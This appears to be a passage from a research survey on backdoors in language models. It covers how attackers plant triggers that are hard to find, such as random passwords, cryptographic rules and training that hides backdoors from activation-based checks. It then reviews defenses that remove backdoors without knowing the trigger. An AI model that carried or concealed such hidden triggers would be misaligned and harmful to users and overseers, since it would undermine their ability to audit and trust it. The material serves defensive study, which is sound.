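| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For the hard rule, every score for both sides stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, even with 10,000 triggers.

The argument predicts this result, but the setting is far from a real audit. Half of all random sequences were triggers, so nobody had to search for one. Sequences of 16 numbers are also too short to justify relying on the cryptographic assumption. Kaneko notes that at this length the weights are hard to recover with gradient-based training, so a specialized algorithm might still recover them.

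The models trained on the hard rule could distinguish the triggers in their training data from the other training sequences with 82–87% accuracy, which means that they had memorized many of the triggers. Under the definition, this is still a failed backdoor because it does not work on fresh triggers. But an attacker could reuse a trigger that the model has memorized.

The experiment's result also depends heavily on drawing the training inputs from D. If the attacker instead used sequences with a single nonzero number, a 1 in the first position would give a label equal to the first binary digit of w₁, a 2 would give the second digit, and so on. Ten labels would determine one weight, and 160 would determine all 16. An algorithm designed for this kind of rule could recover the key from these examples, but a defender with only random sequences would still face the hard problem. Kaneko's definition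 excludes such designed inputs, and no known poisoning attack uses them to make its trigger condition cryptographically hard. It is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning could learn from them.

### Triggers made of several strings

A second experiment used a more familiar kind of trigger, in which the model produces the payload only if the prompt contains every string in a secret list of one to ten strings. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of about a factor of three. With correct labels, the two numbers were the same or one step apart for every list length.

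Kaneko then took away the correct labels. The defender ran Piccolo, a trigger-inversion tool from 2022, on the backdoored model to find inputs that were likely to be triggers. The defender mixed these with ordinary prompts and labeled each input by whether the model produced the payload. The results depended on the length of the list:

| Strings in the trigger | Result with labels from trigger inversion |
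|---|---|
| 1–2 | As good as with correct labels |
| 3–8 | About three times as many examples needed |
| 9 | Some runs never reached 95% accuracy |
| 10 | Most runs never reached it |

The attacker had trained the models to ignore incomplete triggers by pairing prompts that contained only some of the strings with normal answers. The inversion tool must still have found working triggers for most of the shorter lists, or the defender would have had none to learn from. It probably detected small changes in the payload's probability that did not show up in the model's answers. But the tool could measure that probability only because Kaneko gave it the payload, which a real auditor might not know.

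In a third experiment, the triggers were sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns of words. With correct labels, the defender's accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, within 0.02 of the attacker's in each case. These triggers are hard to find with a string search, but a model can learn to recognize them from examples.

### Getting the first trigger

Kaneko's defender starts with labeled triggers, but an auditor who has just received a suspect model usually has none. Kaneko separates obtaining triggers from learning from them, and the theorem covers only the learning. The paper acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and that an attacker can make triggers rare to keep defenders from obtaining them.

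The defender in the proof trains a new model on their own labeled examples and never reads the suspect model's weights. An auditor who can recognize the payload can already classify any input at least as directly, by running the suspect model on it and checking the answer. The auditor still lacks an input that makes the payload appear. A learned classifier could still help screen prompts before they reach the suspect model, but it would not necessarily help produce triggers, just as a key for verifying signatures does not let its holder produce them.

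Khilar describes Kaneko's result as showing that trigger conditions installed by poisoning are "white-box reconstructible", and presents reading a trigger token from the weights as an example. This description omits Kaneko's premise that the defender has labeled triggers. Kaneko's theorem gives no method for finding a trigger in the weights, so the evidence that this is possible comes from Khilar's own experiments on small models.

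Labeled triggers may come from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehavior or from logs of a past attack. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents, so a defender might need only a few hundred triggers to match such an attacker. Ordinary prompts can serve as the non-triggers. Finding the first trigger is often the difficult step.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried that step when they already knew the payload. They trained steering vectors, which are changes to a model's activations, to make the model perform the hidden action without the trigger. They then compared these vectors with interpretable features to infer what the trigger might be. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They also limited the task to triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and excluded arbitrary strings.

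### One random password

An arbitrary password makes the gap between learning and finding as wide as possible. Suppose that an attacker chooses 128 random bits and writes them as 32 hexadecimal digits, s. The attacker then poisons a model so that

$$C(x) = 1 \iff x \text{ contains } s$$

Training can plausibly install this condition. Kaneko's models memorized random sequences that were 160 bits long. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training models to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and weak answers otherwise. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, which taught the model not to respond to just any password.

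An auditor who obtains one prompt that sets off the payload can easily reconstruct the condition by trimming the prompt down to the password. The backdoor therefore falls on the learnable side of Kaneko's division.

Finding that example can be hard. Angluin (1988) showed in *Queries and Concept Learning* that finding one secret string of n bits can take 2ⁿ − 1 tries. The proof uses an opponent who has not yet chosen a string. The opponent answers "no" to each guess and crosses that string off the list. Every answer is consistent with all the remaining strings, so the searcher cannot be certain until only one is left.

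Finding a random 128-bit password by trying strings one at a time takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ tries on average, half the number of possible passwords. That is roughly as much work as forging a secure signature. According to *Two new results about quantum exact learning* (2018), a quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of possible strings, but that is still about 2⁶⁴ queries here, and the model would have to run on a quantum computer.

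A search that finds no trigger is just as uninformative. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) points out that one positive example identifies a rule that accepts only a single string, but that ruling out every such rule requires checking all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs. An auditor who only queries the model therefore cannot establish that it has no such trigger.

Angluin also showed that the same secret strings are easy to learn approximately. The learner draws random labeled examples, and if one is positive, it is the secret string. Otherwise, the learner guesses any string that has not appeared. This guess is almost certainly wrong, but it counts as a success because a string that rarely appears in the examples contributes very little to the error. If D consists of ordinary chats, an auditor could learn the trigger condition in this sense without knowing the password.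 Kaneko's requirement that the backdoor respond to most triggers rules this out for the attacker, but the defender still needs a sample that contains triggers.

### What feedback would change

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the length of a search to how much each answer reveals. If there are K equally likely secrets and each query gives I bits of information about the right one, then finding it with an error probability of at most ε takes at least

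$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

queries. For a 128-bit password and ε = 0.05, the numerator is about 121 bits. If each answer revealed one bit, for example whether the next binary digit was correct, the limit would be 121 queries. If near misses give no signal, an answer is almost always "no", and the auditor learns only that one of 2¹²⁸ passwords is wrong. That is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷ bits, which raises the limit to about 3 × 10³⁸ queries. The formula assumes that every query reveals the same amount, which is roughly true here until the search has covered a large share of the passwords.

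In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on jailbreaks and similar attacks, attackers who saw token probabilities as well as answers needed about a hundred queries instead of about a thousand. Probabilities would help in a password search only if they changed when part of the password was correct.

A backdoor can be "not cryptographic" in Kaneko's sense and still be impossible to find by fuzzing. Fuzzing relies on feedback from inputs that nearly match the trigger, and the theorem does not guarantee that feedback.

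### How the password might still get out

An attacker who can edit the weights could store only a hash of the password s, so reading the weights would not reveal it. An attacker who controls only the training labels cannot force the model to do this, because the rules "the input contains s" and "the input contains a string with the same hash as s" give the same labels on any realistic training set and therefore produce the same model. The weights therefore probably store the password in some less protected form, although nobody has shown that an auditor can always extract it.

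Real models may also respond to inputs that only partly match the trigger. Partial triggers worked to varying degrees in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested a training method that deliberately ties bad behavior to a password so that the developer can block the password later. Variants of the password brought the behavior back.

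Africa and Holmes then tried a trigger that nobody can type. They added a new token to each model's vocabulary, tied the bad behavior to it, and deleted the token before deployment. On two of their tasks, advice about sports and finance, 21 kinds of typed prompt, including lookalikes such as "<z>", barely raised the rate of dangerous answers above that of the original model. A gradient search using the weights recovered much of the behavior in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but failed on Qwen. A search can therefore sometimes find another way to elicit the bad behavior after the original trigger is deleted.

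Reading one trigger token from the weights, as Khilar did, would help little with a random password. If the password were eight tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, knowing one token and its position would still leave 2¹¹² possibilities.

Leaked training data could help much more, because the model may reproduce the whole password, as the heavily poisoned models of Bullwinkel and colleagues often did with their triggers. Even if one of the copy's 32 hexadecimal digits is wrong, the auditor has only 32 × 15 = 480 corrections to try, and if two are wrong, 111,600. But the Harry Potter model of Haselhorst and colleagues did not leak a working trigger, so auditors cannot count on leaks.

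## Removing the behavior without knowing the trigger

The owner of a suspect model may have to decide whether to use it before anyone has found a trigger, and for some backdoors no practical search will find one. The remaining option is to change the model so that the trigger stops working, whatever it is. Ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place, as the sleeper-agents study showed, so researchers have developed more specific methods. It is useful to compare these methods with what an auditor can do once the trigger is known.

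### Removal when the trigger is known

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edit a model's weights to remove a backdoor whose trigger the auditor already has. At each layer, they average the model's activations on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it. The difference, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is a direction b that represents the backdoor. If W is a matrix that writes a layer's output, the simplest edit is

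$$W' = W - b\, b^{\top} W$$

Since bᵀb = 1, it follows that bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix can no longer write anything along b.

In one Gemma 3 model, removing the backdoor direction alone raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse requests. The researchers therefore estimate four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and edit only along the part of b that lies outside them:

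$$u = b - R R^{\top} b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\, (b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

The edit still removes the backdoor direction from the matrix's output, because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and it leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged, because Rᵀu = 0. With a further correction at each layer, the rise in harmful answers shrank to about 6 points.

Kim and colleagues tested this on six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. The payloads were an insult, a fixed refusal and a secret key inserted into code. They also retested several fine-tuning methods. CROW trains the model to change the direction of its activations less from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model, finds the components that these backdoors consistently change, suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. The average attack success rates were:

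| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Weight edit | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |

The weight edit reduced the models' average benchmark performance by less than 1%. CROW almost matched the edit's removal rate on Gemma, but it reduced performance by 15% and raised the share of harmful answers by 20 percentage points.

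Fine-tuning can fail to remove a behavior even when the trigger is known. Training on triggered prompts almost eliminated the insult and refusal payloads, but the code payload still appeared 84–92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, so they probably did little to train the model to ignore the trigger in coding requests. The weight edit did worst when the payload was a refusal, leaving an attack success rate of 15.5% in one Qwen model, because the edit preserves the directions that such a payload uses.

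The edit also targets only the trigger that the auditor found. If the attacker planted several independent backdoors, the others may survive.

### Planting a dummy backdoor and training it away

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes a method for a defender who knows what the attacker wants the model to do but not what triggers it. If the suspected payload is compliance with harmful requests, the method works as follows:

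1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a chosen trigger, "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Another 200 harmful requests without the trigger have refusals as answers. This plants the dummy backdoor.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model again on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time with refusals as answers. This removes the dummy backdoor.

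The defender never trains on the attacker's trigger, but the second step weakens that backdoor too:

| Unknown trigger | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

The whole process takes less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge model rated Llama's ordinary answers slightly higher afterward and Mistral's about half a point lower.

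Extra refusal training alone does not explain the results. When the Llama models were fine-tuned only on refusals of harmful requests, the three backdoors still worked 58%, 88% and 24% of the time. But this comparison does not show that planting the dummy is necessary, because training on refusals that follow an unusual word might be enough.

The success rates for writing styles are also hard to interpret, because the paper counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Harmful requests in biblical style succeeded 72–86% of the time before anyone had planted a biblical trigger. Rewriting a request in that style is apparently enough to avoid many refusals, so the method may be partly repairing a weakness that existed before the trigger was planted.

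The method can also work when the payload is a wrong answer. In one test, a trigger cut Llama's accuracy on math problems to 2%. After the researchers removed a dummy backdoor with the same payload, accuracy on triggered problems rose to 70.5%, close to the 72% on problems without a trigger. In Mistral, the same method lowered accuracy on untriggered problems from 53.5% to 45.5%.

The method mostly fails if the defender guesses the wrong payload. The attacker's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, while the dummy backdoor that the researchers planted and removed made it begin its answers with an insult. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not fall in Mistral.

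### Unlearning one trigger to suppress others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied how far removing one backdoor also removes others with different payloads. It used eight backdoors in six models, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors formed four pairs, which switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and changed the text to capitals or lower case.

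To remove one backdoor, the researchers continued training the model on web text and inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, without changing the text that followed. This taught the model to ignore that trigger. After 20 training steps, they measured all eight backdoors. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress indirectly, and still appeared nearly 100% of the time after backdoors from other pairs were removed.

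To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's components. Let d_a(c) be the average change in component c's activations after the removal of backdoor a, and let d_b(c) be the same for backdoor b. With both measured on prompts that contain b's trigger, the distance between the two removals is

$$\text{distance}(a, b) = \sum_{c} \left| d_a(c) - d_b(c) \right|$$

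Removing backdoor a usually disabled backdoor b too when it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing b did. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and b's remaining success rate was 0.93. As training continued, b kept working almost perfectly until the distance became small enough, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

This measure helps explain past removals, but we can't use it to check a new one, because calculating d_b requires removing behavior b directly, which requires knowing its trigger.

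The treated models scored within about a point of the control on most benchmarks. But much of the drop in scores came from continued training, which the control also received. The smaller Qwen model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 60.3 to about 54 during training on the backdoors and did not recover.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could protect against backdoors an attacker had added by planting harmless ones and later removing them. The developer could plant them during pretraining or in a finished model.

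### Drawing unknown backdoors toward known ones

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, describe a method called Locphylax that does not require a guess about the payload. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and pairs both with the neutral answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulls the activations for the two triggers together. If h_i is the final-layer activation on example i, I₁ and I₂ are the sets of examples for the two triggers, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages over those sets, this term is

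$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|} \sum_{i \in I_k} \left( \lVert h_i - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_2 \rVert^2 \right)$$

It is small when every triggered example is close to both averages, which is possible only if the averages are close to each other.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger then tended to move into the same region, although the defender had never used it. In their examples, the attacker's trigger also began to produce "What can I say" instead of the original payload. They call this overwriting. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear, and the attacker's trigger usually stops working too.

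The main test used a harmless payload, the word "Aha" in front of a verdict on whether a film review was positive. The triggers were a single word, a phrase and a long passage. The average attack success rates were:

| Model | Before | After Locphylax | After the best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 96% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 95% | 3% | 18% |
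| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 99% | 4% | 9% |

Average accuracy on untriggered reviews rose slightly in all three models, and general knowledge scores did not fall. The method also reduced the success rates of backdoors from poisoned preference ratings and from direct edits to the weights to 0–8%. But a sentence-structure trigger for harmful requests still succeeded 23% of the time in Llama 3.

### How much machinery backdoors share

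All three methods assume that training against a known trigger changes components that the unknown backdoor also uses. The dummy-backdoor study provides direct evidence for this. The researchers averaged the change in activations that each trigger caused and compared the directions of these averages. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.8–1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6–0.8 for different types.

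One possible explanation is that any two prompts that produce harmful answers affect the model's activations similarly. To test this, the researchers used GCG to find jailbreaks that produced nearly the same answers as the triggers. The two triggers' effects on activations were more similar to each other than to the jailbreaks' effects, which suggests the backdoors share more than their output. But the comparison covered only 16 prompts, and the model had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made them more alike than a backdoor planted by an attacker and one planted by a defender would be.

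Lin and colleagues found evidence suggesting that, after they added new triggers to one Qwen model, the old backdoor came to depend on the same part of the model as the new ones. Before the addition, disabling a single attention head in the most important layer reduced the original trigger's success by about 40% on average. Afterwards, a different layer was most important, and disabling a head there reduced it by about 94%.

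Backdoors added at different stages of training also share some mechanisms. In the larger of the Gaperon models, Bouger and colleagues found that removing either the French or the German backdoor, both planted during pretraining, removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which they had added much later, weakened both.

The fixed sentences and the failed insult dummy show that sharing has limits. A difference in training may explain why the insult dummy failed when Locphylax's neutral answer worked against many payloads. In the failed test, the model learned both backdoors together, so training rewarded it for giving each trigger its own response. In the Locphylax tests, the defender planted the new triggers later, without any examples that would preserve the attacker's payload, which may make overwriting easier.

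The models may also be learning something simpler than how to suppress backdoors in general. Each of the eight triggers in Bouger and colleagues' main experiments consisted of three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such interruptions. As a check, the researchers changed one trigger to a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The dummy method's results on triggers based on style and sentence structure are more reassuring, but none of the three studies tested a backdoor triggered by a topic.

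An attacker who knows about these methods could try to avoid the shared components. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to produce the same activations on triggered prompts as a clean model. Such training could remove much of the similarity these methods rely on. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* acknowledges that it does not test attackers who adapt in this way.

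### Attacking the model from inside

An older approach avoids planting backdoors. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that makes the model misbehave, which is hard to produce if the trigger is unknown. In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training, which looks for a disturbance of the model's internal activations instead. If h is the activation at some layer and δ is the disturbance, the aim is

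$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \text{loss}\big(\theta;\, h + \delta\big)$$

The inner step finds the δ, up to size ε, that makes the model behave worst. The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well anyway. The defender hopes that some δ will affect later layers the same way the trigger does, which would make it possible to train against the payload without finding the trigger.

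BEEAR, also from 2024, applies this idea to backdoors. It looks for a disturbance that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance. The 2026 dummy-backdoor study retested it on Llama 3.1. BEEAR reduced the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but ratings of the model's ordinary answers fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, so the model would be nearly useless. Ratings fell much less for the other two backdoors, but the Shakespearean trigger still worked 59% of the time, and the sentence-structure trigger 16%. The researchers ran BEEAR with fixed settings as a comparison for their own method, so more careful tuning might improve these results.

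The approach also requires some idea of the payload, because the search needs a definition of bad behavior. A search that tries to make answers start with "Sure" would not reveal a backdoor that puts a political slant on answers to harmless questions.

### Inoculation during training

A developer who suspects a dataset but has not yet trained on it can use inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues add a system prompt to the training data, and this prompt tells the model to show the unwanted behavior. When they remove the prompt after training, the model shows the behavior much less than if it had been trained without the prompt.

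The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising to the model. When the prompt includes an instruction to be malicious, the model already assigns malicious answers a higher probability, so training on them changes its general behavior less.

To test inoculation on backdoors, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. Without inoculation, the trigger made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then inoculated the model by adding a prompt during training that described the assistant as malicious only when an unusual token appeared. This greatly weakened the trigger's effect, although the prompt did not name the trigger and the researchers did not need to know which examples were poisoned. A prompt that called the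 assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger worked much less well.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger still needs to guess roughly what kind it is. The description "an unusual token", for example, would not fit a trigger such as a date or topic. Tan and colleagues found that more accurate descriptions worked better.

The test also measured malicious answers to general questions, not whether the trigger still produced insecure code. In related experiments without triggers, inoculated models continued to write insecure code while behaving better elsewhere. A developer mainly worried about the code could not conclude that inoculation had removed the problem. Some system prompts that had not appeared in training could also bring back the broader misbehavior.

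### Steering without a trigger

Another possibility is steering, which pushes a model toward or away from a behavior by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. If one direction separated backdoored behavior from normal behavior, a defender could steer away from it on every prompt.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this idea on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Without using the triggers, the researchers built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to create sleeper-agent probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect sleeper agents. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoors across a whole model family without breaking the models.

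A direction built from the trigger worked better, which fits Kim and colleagues' results. The trigger-free direction may still be useful as a probe, its original purpose, because a probe only has to react when the backdoor is active, while steering has to change the computation that produces the payload.

Harabor et al. also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. Lin et al. and Bouger et al. both checked general ability with such benchmarks, so their methods may do damage that those scores do not show.

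### Oblivious defense

None of these methods comes with a proof that it works, but there is a proof for some backdoors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a defender can remove them by applying the same procedure to every model, without ever learning whether it contained a backdoor. This is useful because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that attackers can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

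The guarantee depends on the task's correct answers having a mathematical property called random self-reducibility, which lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random other questions. The defender therefore never has to ask the model the question that an attacker chose.

A standard example uses inputs that are strings of bits. Suppose that the correct answer f(x) is 1 if a certain subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For any second string r,

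$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$$

where ⊕ is again "exclusive or". For instance, let the subset be the first and third bits, x = 1011 and r = 0110. Then f(r) = 1. Combining x and r gives 1101, for which f is also 1. Since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, the formula gives f(x) = 0, which is correct because the first and third bits of x contain two ones.

Suppose a suspect model is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, including the attacker's triggers. When a user submits x, the defender picks r at random, asks the model about r and x ⊕ r, and combines the two answers. Each input is completely random on its own, even if the attacker chose x, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 1%, and the combined answer with probability at most 2%. If the defender repeats this 15 times and takes a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is less than one in a billion.

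This works even if the model misbehaves only when its input contains a valid signature. The attacker can put a valid signature in x, but r and x ⊕ r will almost never contain one if triggers are rare among random inputs. Each answer takes 30 queries to the model instead of one.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove two kinds of result:

| Defense | Correct answers must be close to | What the defender gets |
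|---|---|---|
| Local | A linear or polynomial function of real numbers | A corrected answer to each input of interest, with high probability |
| Global | A Fourier-heavy function | A new model without the backdoors |

The local defense extends the idea behind the bit example. A degree-d polynomial's value at x can be computed from its values at d + 1 other points on a line through x, so polynomials of higher degree need more queries. The proof is also harder for real numbers, because it is impossible to choose uniformly among all of them.

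Any yes-or-no function of bits is a weighted sum of functions like the odd-or-even rule above. A Fourier-heavy function is, roughly, one made up of a limited number of terms with large weights. If the answers are written as +1 and −1, changing them on a share ε of the inputs changes each weight by at most 2ε. A backdoor that affects 1% of inputs can shift a weight by no more than 0.02, so a true weight of 0.3 would still stand out. The defender can look for the large weights and build a new function from them. This takes more computation than the local defense, but the defender does not have to correct every later answer.

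Both defenses only query the model, so the defender doesn't need its weights. But nobody has shown that the correct answers to a chatbot's prompts have either structure. ParaFuzz does something loosely similar by paraphrasing incoming text, so that the model doesn't receive the attacker's exact input. Paraphrases are far from random, though, and they leave topic triggers intact. The theorem therefore shows that removal can be easier than detection, but it doesn't give a language model's owner a usable method.

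### Checking that the backdoor is gone

Every result for language models in this section comes from researchers who knew the trigger, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. The owner of a suspect model who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how often it causes the misbehavior, either before or after applying one of these methods.

Running a backdoor detector after treatment doesn't settle whether the backdoor is gone. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of methods on a benchmark of poisoned models and finds that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovers the backdoor itself. If a detector missed the backdoor before treatment, a clean result afterwards is little evidence that the treatment removed it.

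The disappearance of the dummy backdoor is also weak evidence that the attacker's backdoor is gone. In the failed test with the insult dummy, the dummy's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 2% or less in all three models, while the success rate of the attacker's backdoor stayed between 48% and 84%.

A better check is a blind test like the one described earlier for searches. A colleague plants backdoors in copies of the model, and the defender treats the copies without knowing the triggers or payloads. If the test includes 59 backdoors and the method removes them all, the defender can be 95% confident, by the calculation behind the rule of three, that it removes at least 95% of backdoors of the same kinds.

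The copies' training history should match the suspect model's as closely as possible. If the attacker may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, the copies should start from the base model and acquire the test backdoors during similar fine-tuning. Adding the test backdoors to the finished suspect model would make them newer than the attacker's backdoor, and a removal method might remove recent changes more easily than older ones.

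The colleague should also test whether the payload comes back after more training, as it did in the replication of the sleeper-agents study. Such temporary suppression may be common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it examined for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

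Even a low remaining success rate can matter. The dummy-backdoor study measured harmful compliance on 99 prompts, so a result of 1% means one prompt still worked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Even a result of zero out of 99 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three.

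Tests on planted backdoors can support an estimate of how much a treatment reduces risk, but only if the defender also considers backdoors unlike the planted ones. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that the method removes 90% of the kinds tested. If every plausible backdoor is of those kinds, the chance that a working one remains is

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%$$

If half of the plausible backdoors are of other kinds, and the method might not work on those at all, the chance could be as high as

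$$0.10 \times (0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 1) = 5.5\%$$

Planting more backdoors of the same kinds would barely change the second figure, but testing new kinds could.

A treatment that takes nine minutes may be worth applying even if it only halves the risk, provided the model still performs its task well. The defender should keep an untreated copy for further searching, because a failed treatment might make the backdoor harder to find.
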